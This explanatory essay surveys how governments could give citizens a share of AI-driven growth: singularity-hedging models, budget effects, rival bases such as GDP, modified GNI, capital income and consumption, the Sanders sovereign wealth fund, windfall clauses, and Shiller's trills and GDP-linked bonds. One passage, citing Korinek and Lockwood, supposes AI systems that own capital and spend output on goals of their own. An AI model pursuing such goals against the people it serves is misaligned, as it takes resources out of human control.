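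*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models a boom that hurts most households. AI agents generated the paper from a set of automated tests and an outline by Andrew Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board and wrote the preface. In the model, a typical household has a risk aversion of 4 and faces a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. In the main case, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. The gains go to people who hold private stakes in AI companies, which the household cannot buy.

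The household can buy publicly traded shares in AI companies, whose dividends grow faster than the economy after the jump. These shares pay most when the household is poorest, so it accepts a high price for them. If the chance of a singularity is 1% a year, AI shares cost about 26 times their annual dividend, against 13 times for other shares. If the chance is 0.5% a year, the AI multiple is only 1.4 times the multiple for other shares, instead of twice as high. A chance that the singularity causes human extinction also lowers the premium, because no investment pays out then. Chen chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they are weak evidence about why real AI shares are expensive. But they do show how much a worried household might value a claim that pays out in an AI boom, and a public share claim would provide one to people with no money to invest.

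Chen compares the waste from government transfers with growth. In the model, taxing AI owners and paying the money to households wastes a fraction of the revenue, and that fraction rises with the tax rate. If the fraction is half the tax rate, a 20% tax would waste a tenth of what it raises and restore the household's old consumption in the main case. In a larger singularity, where total consumption rises tenfold and the household's consumption halves, a tax of less than 4% would be enough to do this. In that same case, with a 30% tax and much heavier waste, the household would consume 3.5 times as much as before.

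This arithmetic is easy to check by hand, but it assumes that the tax does not shrink output and that owners cannot move their wealth out of the tax's reach. In the same model, a household without insurance might rationally try to block AI development that would raise total consumption. Chen warns in the preface that this result is incorrect as written and holds only if there is no risk of extinction.

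### What a share does to the budget

Tax revenue rises and falls with output, so a share claim costs the government less when it has less money. Suppose output is 100, taxes take 30% of it, and the claim starts at 10%, which leaves 20 for everything else. If output falls to 80, revenue falls to 24. A fixed claim still costs 10 and leaves 14, while a share claim costs 8 and leaves 16. GDP-linked bonds are based on the same reasoning.

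Dynan and colleagues estimate how faster growth would affect the US federal budget over thirty years if Congress changed nothing. Official projections show federal debt rising from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%. If AI raises annual productivity growth in most of the private economy by half a percentage point, GDP is 16% higher at the end of the period and debt is 39 percentage points of GDP lower. Revenue accounts for only 2 of those points, because it barely rises as a fraction of GDP. Another 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. The remaining 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP. Social Security, for example, raises the pensions of people who have already retired only in line with prices.

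The American budget would gain from an AI boom mainly because much of the spending the government has promised does not grow with output. A price-indexed claim would add to that gain. One that would have cost 7% of GDP without AI would cost 6% if GDP were 16% higher. A 10% share would cost 10% of GDP in both cases, so its recipients would receive money that the government would otherwise have saved. Dynan and colleagues doubt that the government would save it. Federal revenue as a share of GDP has shown no trend in sixty years, and Congress has also kept many kinds of spending roughly stable as a share of GDP. If that continued, recipients of a fixed claim would probably get some increases, but they would have to win each one politically.

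A share steadies the budget only if revenue keeps up with output, and in an AI boom it might not. In the researchers' most disruptive scenario, productivity growth is one percentage point higher and all the extra income goes to rich owners of capital. They estimate that the federal government would collect about 15% of this income, compared with the 25.9% that the richest fifth of households pay on average. Debt therefore falls by 49 points, whereas it would fall by 94 points if labour income made up its usual part of the gains. The 49-point fall is no larger than in a scenario with half the extra growth, where the richest fifth receive the gains as both wages and capital income.

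At a 15% tax rate, each extra $100 of output brings in $15 of tax. A claim on 10% of output takes $10 of that, leaving $5 for pensions, health care, defence and other costs that rise as the country gets richer. A government that promises a share of GDP therefore needs a tax system that reaches capital income as well as wages. Dynan and colleagues note that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment, and would raise less if capital could move abroad.

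Insurance is possible only while both sides are still uncertain. Owners of AI companies might accept a share claim today in exchange for smaller payments in a slump, but they would have no such reason once a boom had arrived. Dynan and colleagues argue that if the gains go mostly to rich owners, waiting for proof may rule out some policies, because the owners' political influence will have grown. They suggest, among other things, legislating triggers in advance, so that public purchases of company shares, for example, would begin automatically if capital's share of income passed a set level.

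## A share of what: output, capital income, consumption or AI companies

Ray's universal basic share takes a fraction of GDP, but a legislature could apply the same percentage to a different total. Some totals that look like natural measures of AI's gains could shrink relative to the economy, or even in money terms, while the country gets richer. Companies and governments can also manipulate some totals much more easily than others.

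| Base | What it captures | How it could shrink or lag while the country grows richer | Who could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Output produced inside the country | Firms replace local staff with AI services from abroad | Multinationals that move patents; the government that defines and revises GDP |
| GNI | Residents' income from home and abroad | Foreign owners receive more of the profits | The same multinationals and government |
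| Capital income | Profits, interest and rent | Owners move profits abroad | Companies, through their accounts |
| AI revenue | What customers pay for AI software | Software becomes abundant and cheap | AI companies, by charging for hardware instead |
| Consumption | What households buy, including imports | Output goes into data centres and machines | Sellers who evade tax; a government that exempts some goods |
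| AI company value | The profits that investors expect | Competition passes the gains to customers | Officials who value unlisted shares; companies that restructure |

A government can owe the public a share of one quantity and fund it by taxing another. If it owes 10% of GDP and raises the money with a consumption tax, the tax rate has to rise when GDP grows faster than consumption.

### GDP, GNI and the Irish jump of 2015

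The first official figures showed Ireland's real GDP growing 26.3% in 2015, as Equitable Growth's *Ireland's spectacular economic growth reveals a stark truth about corporate tax avoidance* reported. The increase came from a few multinational companies moving ownership of patents and other intellectual property to Ireland, and it did not make the Irish a quarter richer. The OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) explains that companies make such moves partly to reduce their tax, and that the income from the property then counts toward the new host country's output. According to eolas Magazine, the relocations added about €300 billion to Ireland's capital stock. Khder et al. found no similar rise in employment or physical capital.

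GNI ought to handle this better because it leaves out profits that belong to foreigners, but FitzGerald pointed out in *Time to fix the problem of our leprechaun economics data* that gross national product, which is almost the same as GNI, also rose by almost 20%. The cause is depreciation, the yearly loss in an asset's value that a company deducts before calculating its profit. Suppose a foreign company moves a patent to Ireland and earns €100 from it in a year. The company deducts €60 for depreciation, leaving a profit of €40, and pays €5 of that in Irish tax. GDP rises by €100. GNI excludes only the €35 of profit that goes to the foreign owners, so it rises by €65, although people in Ireland have gained only the €5 in tax.

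The economist Philip Lane, then governor of Ireland's central bank, subtracted the depreciation on foreign-owned capital as well as the profit (Lane 2017). In the simplest case, that leaves the country's wages plus the tax that foreign companies pay.

Lane also chaired the group that Ireland's Central Statistics Office had asked for a better measure, according to the office's *ESRG press statement Feb 2017* (2017). The office adopted the group's proposal and now publishes modified gross national income, or GNI*. It put this measure at €189 billion for 2016, compared with a GDP of €276 billion, according to The Irish Times' *CSO acknowledges problems with headline indicators*.

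The gap has since widened. In 2025, GNI was €430.0 billion, according to the Central Statistics Office's *GNI* and De-Globalised Results*. The office subtracted €69.4 billion for depreciation on intellectual property and imported research, €16.3 billion for the income of foreign companies that had moved their legal headquarters to Ireland, and €10.3 billion for depreciation on leased aircraft. That left a modified GNI of €334.0 billion, or 55.4% of the GDP of €602.4 billion. A public claim to 10% of GDP would have cost 18% of modified GNI.

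Irish GDP is also an erratic base. McNamara's *Multinational investment a roaring success but Ireland needs stronger domestic performance* gives the first estimate of growth in 2025 as 12.3%. The Central Statistics Office's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* (2026) cut this to 8.0% and put the growth of modified GNI at 4.7%. In the first quarter of 2026, GDP was 13% lower than a year earlier, according to Alliance News' *Ireland quarterly economic growth upwardly revised* (2026), although spending inside Ireland rose slightly during the quarter. A payment tied to quarterly GDP would have fallen by 13% over that year for reasons almost unrelated to the people receiving it.

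Any country that hosts foreign-owned AI models or data centres could have the same problem. In the patent example, a government that had promised its residents 10% of GDP would owe them another €10 but collect only €5 in tax. If it had promised 10% of GNI, it would owe another €6.50, still more than it collects. Each such patent the country attracted would make either promise harder to keep. If it had promised 10% of modified GNI, it would owe only another 50 cents.

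Many more countries will buy AI from companies that book their profits elsewhere. Suppose a local firm sells $100 of services, pays $60 in wages and keeps $40 as profit. It then replaces its staff with a $30 AI subscription from abroad. The owners' profit rises to $70, but the firm's contribution to GDP falls from $100 to $70, because imports don't count. GDP recovers only when the former staff find other work. GDP never includes the AI company's profit, and GNI includes only the dividends the company pays to resident shareholders.

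Modified GNI is the safest of these measures for Ireland, but statisticians designed it to remove the distortions that patents, company headquarters and aircraft cause in Ireland's accounts. Another country would need its own list of subtractions, and whoever wrote the list would influence the size of everyone's payment.

### Capital income and AI revenue

If most of AI's gains go to owners, a legislature might promise a share of capital income, or of what AI companies earn from their software. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) explains why these two bases could move in opposite directions. In its model, physical capital such as factories, chips and robots produces output by following instructions, which come from people's thinking or from AI software. Physical capital and instructions are complements, meaning neither is much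 use without the other. When one becomes abundant, most of the income goes to whoever owns the scarce one.

A simple version of their formula gives output as Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ K + 0.5 ÷ S), where K is physical capital and S is the supply of instructions. Suppose AI software supplies all the instructions, and K stays at 1 while the software improves.

| Supply of instructions from software | Output | Software's share of income | Physical capital's share | Income from software |
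|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 91% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 99% | 0.02 |

The country is almost twice as rich in the last row as in the first, but software earns one twenty-fifth as much. A public claim on AI revenue would have shrunk with those earnings.

Growiec and colleagues also find that software's share of income eventually falls towards zero in each of their main scenarios. If AI remains a tool that needs human direction, people's thinking is the scarce input, and income eventually divides between workers and owners of physical capital much as it did before AI. If AI takes over some essential tasks but not others, people move to the remaining tasks, where they are scarce and well paid, though software may earn a great deal for longer. If AI can do every essential task, the share of human work also falls to zero, and the share of physical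 capital rises towards one. Software's share may surge temporarily first, because software replaces workers before chips and robots run short.

The last result depends on software continuing to improve faster than companies can build hardware. Elsewhere in the paper, the economists assume that physical capital and instructions grow at the same rate in the long run, which would keep both shares constant in their formula. They also leave open how much market power companies will have, and a company with a lasting monopoly on the best model could charge far more than the table implies. The direction of the result is still plausible wherever several companies sell similar models, because copying software costs almost nothing while building a chip factory costs a great deal.

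AI revenue is also easy to manipulate. A token tax, which charges for each small unit of text a model produces, needs a price or a count for the software. Growiec and colleagues think owners could manipulate the price of AI services more easily than the rent on physical capital. For example, a company that sells both software and computing time could give the software away and charge more for the computing time.

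They therefore favour either giving everyone a stake in capital or paying a basic income out of capital taxes. The basic income would keep inequality down only if it rose with total capital income, and they predict that owners would lobby for it to grow more slowly. Suppose capital income grows 15% a year and the basic income starts at 10% of it. If owners persuade the legislature to raise the payment by only 10% a year, it will fall to 6.4% of capital income after a decade. Recipients might not object much, because their payment would have grown 2.6-fold.

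Capital owners can also move assets abroad or understate their value. To avoid this, governments could auction permits to build chips and robots and distribute the proceeds to citizens, as the AI Futures Project suggests. Growiec and colleagues expect these auctions to be harder to evade because companies pay before they build.

*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates how productive AI would have to be for a public share of its profits to fund a basic income. The target is $12,000 a year for every American adult, or about 11% of GDP. In the model, 42% of tasks are automatable and AI creates no new jobs. The government gets 14.5% of the income from AI capital, about the effective US corporate tax rate, and running costs use up a large part of that income. Nayebi concludes that AI would need to be five to six times as productive as earlier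 automation on those tasks, or about three times if the public share rises to a third.

The first of these figures cannot be right. After running costs take half of capital income, the government keeps 14.5% of the other half, or 7.25% of the total. Even if capital received all of GDP, the government would collect only 7.25% of GDP. The error arises because the formula holds the ratio of capital to output constant as AI improves, which allows capital's share of income to exceed 100%. With a public share of a third, the government could collect the sum, but only if AI capital earned about 66% of GDP. The size of the public share therefore matters more than the model's main result suggests, and no improvement in AI can make up for a share that is too small.

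Nayebi also finds that competition among AI companies makes the basic income harder to fund, because it reduces their profits. The public loses nothing overall, since customers pay less for AI, but a claim on AI profits would shrink. The government and the recipients would therefore both have a reason to tolerate a monopoly.

### Consumption, and output that nobody consumes

Consumption has a large advantage for a country that buys its AI from abroad, because household spending includes imports. A tax on household purchases covers a foreign AI subscription wherever the seller books its profits. Consumption is also unaffected by most of the movements that distort Irish GDP. Personal spending in Ireland rose by 2.6% in 2025, while GDP rose by 8.0%.

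Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect consumption to be the main tax base in the first of two stages, when machines do most of the work but people still consume most of the output. Taxes on wages can no longer raise much revenue at that point. In their model, a government can collect at most s ÷ (1 + εs) of output from wages, where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of output when the labour share is 60% to under 10% when it is 10%.

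They prefer taxing consumption to taxing the ordinary return on capital because a constant consumption tax does not discourage saving. A person pays the same rate whether they spend now or in ten years. In effect, the tax falls on wages and on the wealth people already have when it begins. A 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on both.

Consumption can still lag behind output. Korinek and Lockwood put American consumption at about two thirds of income, so a claim to 15% of consumption would pay about 10% of GDP. If an AI boom drew so much money into data centres and robots that consumption fell to 40% of output, the same claim would pay 6% of GDP. Consumption would probably catch up later if the investment went into machines that serve people.

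In the second stage, consumption might never catch up with output. Korinek and Lockwood imagine AI systems that own the capital and reinvest most of the output, or spend it on goals of their own, such as building more infrastructure. Most output could also be reinvested if a few human owners already have everything they want to buy. Purchases of chips and power plants would still count as investment in GDP, but a tax on household spending would not apply to them.

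The government then has to take part of the AI systems' capital each year, a decision the two economists compare to harvesting. Suppose capital of 100 grows to 120 over a year, after the AI systems' own spending. If the government takes 20% of that, people get 24, but only 96 remains and the capital shrinks each year. If it takes 4%, people get 4.8 and the remaining 115.2 keeps growing. After nine years, people get more each year from the 4% harvest than from the 20% one.

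In their main case, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4% a year, however productive the AI is. The tax applies to the whole stock of capital as well as the year's gain, so it takes a much larger share of the gain than 4%. In the example, the tax of 4.8 is 24% of the gain of 20. If the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer than the main case assumes, they should take more while they are still relatively poor. For one standard set of values, Korinek and Lockwood calculate a rate of about 11%, which would take almost two thirds of the gain.

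The model assumes that the government can still collect from the AI systems and that the systems do not invest less in response. A small country whose AI is owned abroad could face much the same problem well before any AI system owned capital. Growiec and colleagues note that, for a country's residents, it makes no difference whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the income.

### The value of AI companies

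In June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would tie public payments to the value of AI companies. Each large AI company would pay a tax in new shares until the Treasury held half of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and a founder who had owned 20% would own 10%. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robots.

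According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the shares would be worth about $7 trillion, and a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The dividend would total $350 billion a year. At the same rate, the fund would need to be worth over $60 trillion to match the $9,000 per person that a 10% share of GDP would pay.

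Share prices reflect what investors expect, so a claim on company value can rise long before the profits arrive, and it can fall while AI is making the country richer. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have struggled to make a profit while spending hundreds of billions of dollars of investors' money. If competition forces them to sell AI cheaply, other businesses and their customers will get most of the gains, and the fund will own half of companies that earn less than investors expected. The bill averages the fund's value over the months of a single year, which would do little to soften a long fall in share prices.

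The fund may also lack the cash for its payouts, because fast-growing companies often pay no dividends and, under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell its shares. Congress would then have to find the $350 billion elsewhere or choose to sell shares. Congress would also decide each year how to divide the money between direct payments and purposes such as health care and housing, so no citizen would have a right to $1,000.

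Several groups could influence the base. The Treasury would value shares that have no market price, using a recent transaction, an appraisal or another reasonable method. Large companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest, and would gain by assigning as little value to it as possible. The fund's representatives on company boards could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit, which may be good policy but could reduce the dividend. A government that wanted a larger dividend would be tempted to put profit first. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) made this point about the voluntary stakes that President Trump has discussed with AI companies, since even 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion.

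A standard economic argument for taking shares once instead of taxing profits every year is that a surprise levy on existing capital cannot discourage investment that has already happened. Korinek and Lockwood accept the logic but consider such a levy impractical, because owners would call it expropriation and investors would expect another. Sanders's version would not surprise companies founded later. Each would owe half its shares once its AI receipts passed $200 million, so its founders and investors would plan for the loss from the start.

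In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a gentler version, a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* cites reports that OpenAI could donate shares to start the fund. A donation would avoid expropriation, but the donor would decide how much to give.

A windfall clause is also voluntary, but AI companies commit in advance to share exceptional profits instead of company value. In the version known as the Windfall Clause, the share rises through brackets, as in an income tax, and the brackets are set as percentages of world output. Suppose world output is $120 trillion. A company might owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of that, 1% on profits from there up to 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. At those rates, a company with a profit of $100 billion would owe nothing. One with a profit of $2.4 trillion,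 or 2% of world output, would owe about $251 billion, or roughly $30 for each person on Earth.

Companies can change their own profits much more easily than they can manipulate world output. If the $2.4 trillion went to three equal companies instead of one, they would owe about $20 billion in total. The commitment therefore insures against one company becoming far richer than the rest, but would pay almost nothing if AI made a dozen companies very rich.

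### Owning the capital or taxing it

The choice between a share of company value and a share of GDP is also a choice about who controls the machines. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives citizens. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do people's jobs.

| Proposal, from least to most control | What citizens can do |
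|---|---|
| Philanthropy by the owners | Hope that it continues |
| Universal basic income | Vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Act through a government that is also a shareholder, wherever the company moves |
| Universal basic capital | Vote their own shares and receive the dividends directly |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shut down machines that they own |

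The case for more control starts from the idea that democracy and the welfare state may have grown because elites needed workers, who could strike. If machines do the work, people lose that power, and the government may eventually stop paying them. A kill switch would give them back something like the power to strike. Trammell and Ho recognise the danger of fitting one to critical infrastructure, and they include it mainly to show how far the principle could go.

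Their reply is that rich countries already make large, lasting transfers to people whose labour earns little, especially the elderly but also disabled people. Taxpayers sustain these transfers by supporting a legal system that makes everyone else pay too. The example is encouraging but not very close to the case that worries people, in which a small group owns nearly all the capital. Most taxpayers expect to be old one day, and most pensioners once worked, but the members of that group would have no such reason to support a basic income.

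Shares are safer in some ways, because a fund can own companies in any country and so receive AI profits that no domestic tax would reach. Norway's fund holds more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen, in companies around the world. But shares also depend on the state to enforce property rights. The Sanders bill would halve existing owners' stakes in AI companies, and a later Congress could do the same to the public's shares.

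The owners would at least have a legal case. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* says companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional. Someone whose basic income Congress had cut usually would not have a case. Shares in citizens' own names would therefore be harder for a legislature to take back than a cash payment or a government-owned fund. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell these shares, because ownership would otherwise soon become concentrated again.

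## Bonds that pay a fraction of GDP

Investors can buy a share of company profits but not of a country's whole income. In Canada, pay made up about two thirds of GDP and corporate profits about a fifth when Kamstra and Shiller (2008), in *The Case for Trills*, proposed a bond that would pay a share of all of GDP. They called it a trill because each one would pay a trillionth of GDP every year. Kamstra and Shiller (2009) made the same proposal to the US government in a paper also titled *The Case for Trills*.

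### The trill

The national government would sell trills to investors, as it sells ordinary bonds. Each trill would pay its holder a trillionth of nominal GDP every year, forever. The government would never have to repay the purchase price, although it could buy trills back on the open market. Kamstra and Shiller suggested basing each payment on the GDP estimate available on a fixed date, such as three months after the end of the fiscal year.

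A Canadian trill would have paid about C$1.40 a year in 2008. Shiller later put the US payment at $15.09, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Shiller on Trills*. A US trill would now pay roughly $33 a year, more than twice that. This estimate is based on an official release, reposted by Accounting Support (2026), that put the US current-account deficit for the last quarter of 2025 at $190.7 billion, or 2.4% of GDP. Those figures imply annual GDP of about $32 trillion, and the estimate allows for growth since then.

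The trill, like any share of nominal GDP, needs no separate inflation adjustment. An inflation-indexed bond also keeps up with prices, but not with real output growth.

Kamstra and Shiller expected labour to become scarcer in this century and returns on capital to fall, which is the opposite of what many people now fear from AI. A trill would protect its holder in either case, because GDP includes both wages and profits.

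Kamstra and Shiller estimated what Canadian investors would have paid for a trill in each year from the early 1960s. The coupon yield, which is the annual payment divided by the price, was usually below 2.5% and just above 1% by 2005. This low yield understates the government's cost, because the payment keeps growing. With that growth included, holders would have earned just over 12.5% a year over half a century, against just under 10% on long-term government bonds. That return depends on the large risk premium (the extra return investors demand for bearing risk) that they assumed. A second method, based on how closely a trill's value would follow the stock market, gave a premium of 1.35 percentage points over short-term government debt.

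### What an endless, growing payment is worth

A payment next year is worth less than the same payment today, because a buyer could invest the money in the meantime. If the buyer requires a return of r, a payment D due next year is worth D ÷ (1 + r) now. If payments then grow at rate g forever, the one after that is worth D(1 + g) ÷ (1 + r)², and so on. As long as r is larger than g, each term is smaller than the last and the series adds up to

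P = D ÷ (r − g)

This is the Gordon growth formula, which analysts also use to value company shares. In 2009 Shiller thought an American trill would sell for about $1,400 and yield 1%, according to Aleph Blog, an investment blog whose author reached nearly the same yield. A payment of $14 on a price of $1,400 implies that the required return, r, is one percentage point above the growth rate, g. The blog assumed nominal growth of 3.4% a year, so the required return is 4.4%.

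| Expected nominal growth, forever | r − g | Price of a trill paying $14 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 2.0 points | $700 |
| 2.9% | 1.5 points | $933 |
| 3.4% | 1.0 point | $1,400 |
| 3.9% | 0.5 points | $2,800 |
| 4.4% | 0 | no finite price |

If investors discount a trill's payments at a rate one percentage point above expected GDP growth, half a point of extra growth doubles its price. With a full extra point, every future payment is worth the same today, and because the payments never end, their sum is infinite. Critics took this as proof that trills make no sense. Crossing Wall Street's *Trills Just Don't Make Sense* (2010) concluded that the US Treasury would be irrational to issue them when it could borrow the same money for less.

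Uncertainty about growth also raises the price. If growth is equally likely to be 2.9% or 3.9% forever, average growth is still 3.4%, but the trill is worth the average of $933 and $2,800, or about $1,870. Kamstra and Shiller make the same point with a company whose dividend might grow at 7% or 13%. Taken literally, the formula gives a trill an infinite price if there is any chance of permanent growth above 4.4%, and many forecasts for AI imply such a chance.

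No investor would pay an infinite price, and the formula goes wrong in two ways when growth is fast. First, it assumes the growth lasts forever. Suppose a trill's payment starts at $14, grows 15% a year until the tenth payment, and grows 3.4% a year after that. If buyers still require a 4.4% return, the trill is worth about $3,500. That is two and a half times the original price, but a pension fund could pay it.

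It also assumes that r stays put while g rises. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and companies that want to build data centres compete for whatever savings there are. Both push up the return that investors can demand. Economists often write the link as r = ρ + γg, where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future for its own sake, g is growth in consumption per person and γ is relative risk aversion. Leaving out inflation, population growth and risk, the gap in the price formula becomes

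r − g = ρ + (γ − 1)g

With a risk aversion of 1, the price is the same multiple of the payment however fast the economy grows. With a risk aversion of 2 and ρ at 1%, the price falls from 33 times the payment at 2% growth to about 6 times at 15%. Only people with a risk aversion below 1 would bid the price up without limit as growth rose. In the example of the ten fast payments, if the required return rose to 16% for that decade, the trill would be worth about $1,270, slightly less than without the boom.

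This argument's weak point is its assumption that investors share in the growth. If a boom makes a few AI owners rich and leaves everyone else's consumption flat, ordinary savers have no reason to demand a higher return. They would pay extra for a trill, as the household in Chen's model does for AI shares. Whether fast AI growth makes a perpetual share of output expensive or cheap therefore depends partly on who gets the gains.

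The cost of a public claim is better stated as a share of tax revenue than as a lump sum. A promise of 10% of GDP forever is worth ten times GDP if r − g is one percentage point and twenty times GDP if it is half a point. Tax revenue of 30% of GDP is worth thirty and sixty times GDP in the same two cases, so the claim takes a third of revenue either way. Similarly, Aleph Blog complains that a trill's coupon would double every 21 years, but at 3.4% growth GDP would double in that time too.

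### Growth in the interest or growth in the principal

The trill has no repayment date, but most proposed GDP-linked bonds do. They differ in whether growth changes the interest or the principal, the amount the government owes.

In Shiller's design, both the principal and the interest follow the level of nominal GDP. If GDP rises 50% over the life of the bond, the government repays 150 for every 100 it borrowed, and pays interest on the principal as it grows. In 2004, Eduardo Borensztein and Paolo Mauro proposed keeping the principal fixed and letting the interest rate move with real growth. The rate rises or falls by one point for each point that growth is above or below expectations. *Growth-Linked Bonds* (Griffith-Jones and Hertova, 2013) describes a version by Daniel Schydlowsky in which the interest moves in the same way, but any extra interest reduces the principal and any shortfall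 increases it.

The table compares them for a government whose debt equals a year's GDP. There is no inflation, everyone expected growth of 3%, and an ordinary bond pays 3% interest. The Shiller bond pays no interest, because its principal is already expected to grow by 3%. Taxes exactly cover all spending except interest, which the government borrows to pay.

| Bond | Growth of −2%: interest due, and debt at year end | Growth of 15%: interest due, and debt at year end |
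|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3% of the debt; 105% of GDP | 3% of the debt; 90% of GDP |
| Borensztein and Mauro | nothing; 102% of GDP | 15% of the debt; 100% of GDP |
| Schydlowsky | nothing; 105% of GDP | 15% of the debt; 90% of GDP |
| Shiller | nothing; 100% of GDP | nothing until repayment; 100% of GDP |

With Schydlowsky's bond, the government owes the same as it would on an ordinary bond but pays at different times, so investors carry none of the growth risk. The Borensztein and Mauro bond shares that risk, but imperfectly in a slump, because its formula gives interest of −2%, which bondholders will not pay. In an AI boom it could be very expensive, since a government with this much debt would owe interest worth 13% of that year's GDP.

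Economists disagree about which design is better for a government. Griffith-Jones and Hertova favour Borensztein and Mauro's because it cuts the interest bill as soon as growth falls. Consiglio and Zenios, in *Pricing and hedging GDP-linked bonds in incomplete markets* (2018), found that both types can benefit a government, with an advantage for bonds that link the interest. The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body, prefers Shiller's in its note *Sovereign GDP-Linked Bonds* (2017) because the debt ratio then steadies by itself. Under Borensztein and Mauro's design, a government has to use the interest it saves to pay down debt to steady the ratio, and it may prefer to spend the money.

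The note also considers indexing bonds to wages. In 2014 Uruguay sold about $1 billion of wage-indexed bonds, about 5% of its debt, to a state-owned insurer that owed its customers payments tied to earnings. Such bonds suit insurers and pension funds, but wages seldom fall in a recession, so the government gets little relief when its tax revenue drops.

A working group of investment managers, lawyers and Bank of England economists turned Shiller's design into a model contract for an imaginary country called Arcadia. In ICMA's *London Term Sheet* (2017), the payments are:

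Half-yearly interest = principal × (base interest rate ÷ 2) × (GDP now ÷ GDP at the start)

Repayment = principal × (GDP now ÷ GDP at the start) × principal factor

"GDP now" is nominal GDP from up to six months earlier, because statisticians need time to produce a usable estimate. In the worked example in ICMA's *Payment structure on GDP-linked bonds* (2016), Arcadia borrows 100 at a base rate of 1%. After two years the GDP index has risen from 101.44 to 113.69, so the principal has grown to 112.08 and the half-yearly interest is 0.56. A government can multiply the final repayment by a principal factor between 0 and 1 and offer higher interest in return. A factor of 0.9 would cut the 112.08 repayment to about 100.9.

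The contract has an optional floor, under which investors get back at least their original principal, and it lets them demand early repayment if the government stops meeting data standards. The drafters found limited demand for a perpetual bond, so they suggested a life of more than ten years, long enough to cover several business cycles. A fixed life also keeps the price finite. If growth equals the required return of 4.4%, a perpetual bond would have an infinite price, but twenty annual payments that start at $14 are worth about $270.

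### Why the debt ratio holds steady

Governments and their lenders watch debt as a fraction of GDP, since tax revenue tends to follow GDP. Call that fraction d. Over a year, ordinary debt grows by the interest rate i, while GDP grows by g. The government can reduce the debt with a primary surplus, which is tax revenue minus all spending except interest. With that surplus written as b, a fraction of GDP, the ratio at the end of the year is

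new d = d × (1 + i) ÷ (1 + g) − b

A slump raises the debt-to-GDP ratio even if the government borrows nothing new, because GDP is the denominator. With debt at 100% of GDP, interest at 4% and a balanced budget before interest, 4% growth leaves the ratio at 100%, while a 2% contraction raises it to 106%.

With Shiller's bond, the principal itself grows by g, and the government pays interest at a rate c on the new amount. The debt is therefore multiplied by (1 + g)(1 + c), and dividing by (1 + g) removes growth altogether:

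new d = d × (1 + c) − b

The surplus b still moves with the economy, because a recession cuts tax revenue, so the ratio is steadier but not constant.

The Bank of England paper *Sovereign GDP-linked bonds* (Benford, Best and Joy, 2016) estimated the size of the effect. It simulated a million possible twenty-year futures for a rich country with debt of about 100% of GDP, with shocks to growth, interest rates and the surplus like those of 1999 to 2015. In the worst 1% of futures, debt reached at least 175% of GDP if it was all ordinary debt, and at least 120% if it was all GDP-linked. Investors would probably want extra interest for taking on the risk, and a premium of one percentage point raised the GDP-linked figure to 140%.

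That is a large reduction, even with the premium, but it requires a government to replace its entire debt. Benford and colleagues also note that the benefit would be smaller where interest rates fall in a recession, as they probably would in countries whose currency other governments hold as reserves. The United States, which Shiller most wanted to persuade, is the clearest example. The shocks in their analysis also come from years without an AI boom. If growth ran at 15% for ten years and the government still paid 4% on ordinary bonds, growth alone would shrink its debt from 100% of GDP to 37%. A government with Shiller bonds would still owe 100%, and the difference would go to its bondholders.

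### Why governments have not issued them

Benford and colleagues found that by 2016 no government had issued a bond whose payments rise and fall evenly with GDP, and no large government has done so at scale since. Singapore came fairly close in 2001 with its New Singapore Shares, which paid 3%, plus the growth rate when growth was positive.

Cost is one obstacle. Estimates of the premium for GDP risk run from 0.35 to 1.5 percentage points a year, and on debt equal to GDP each point costs taxpayers 1% of GDP a year. Buyers would also want a premium for novelty, because the bond would have no track record, and for poor liquidity, because they might struggle to sell it quickly at a fair price. The novelty premium on Argentina's warrants was high. Kamstra and Shiller noted that treasuries see their job as borrowing cheaply and keeping the market for ordinary bonds deep, not as managing the country's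 risks.

Demand may also be weak. Some funds' rules require bonds that guarantee the principal, and pension funds whose payouts follow prices may be satisfied with inflation-indexed bonds. Aleph Blog's *The Trill is Gone* doubted that Shiller's 1% yield would hold for large issues, because only a small minority of US Treasury debt has a maturity of more than twenty years. Shiller had already seen a similar market fail, the one for house-price futures that he had helped to create. In an interview, *Robert Shiller on Trills, Housing and Market Valuations* (Richards 2010), he compared those futures to a party that people attend only if they expect everyone else to come. A dealer had turned away a $10 million order from a potential investor because the market was too small.

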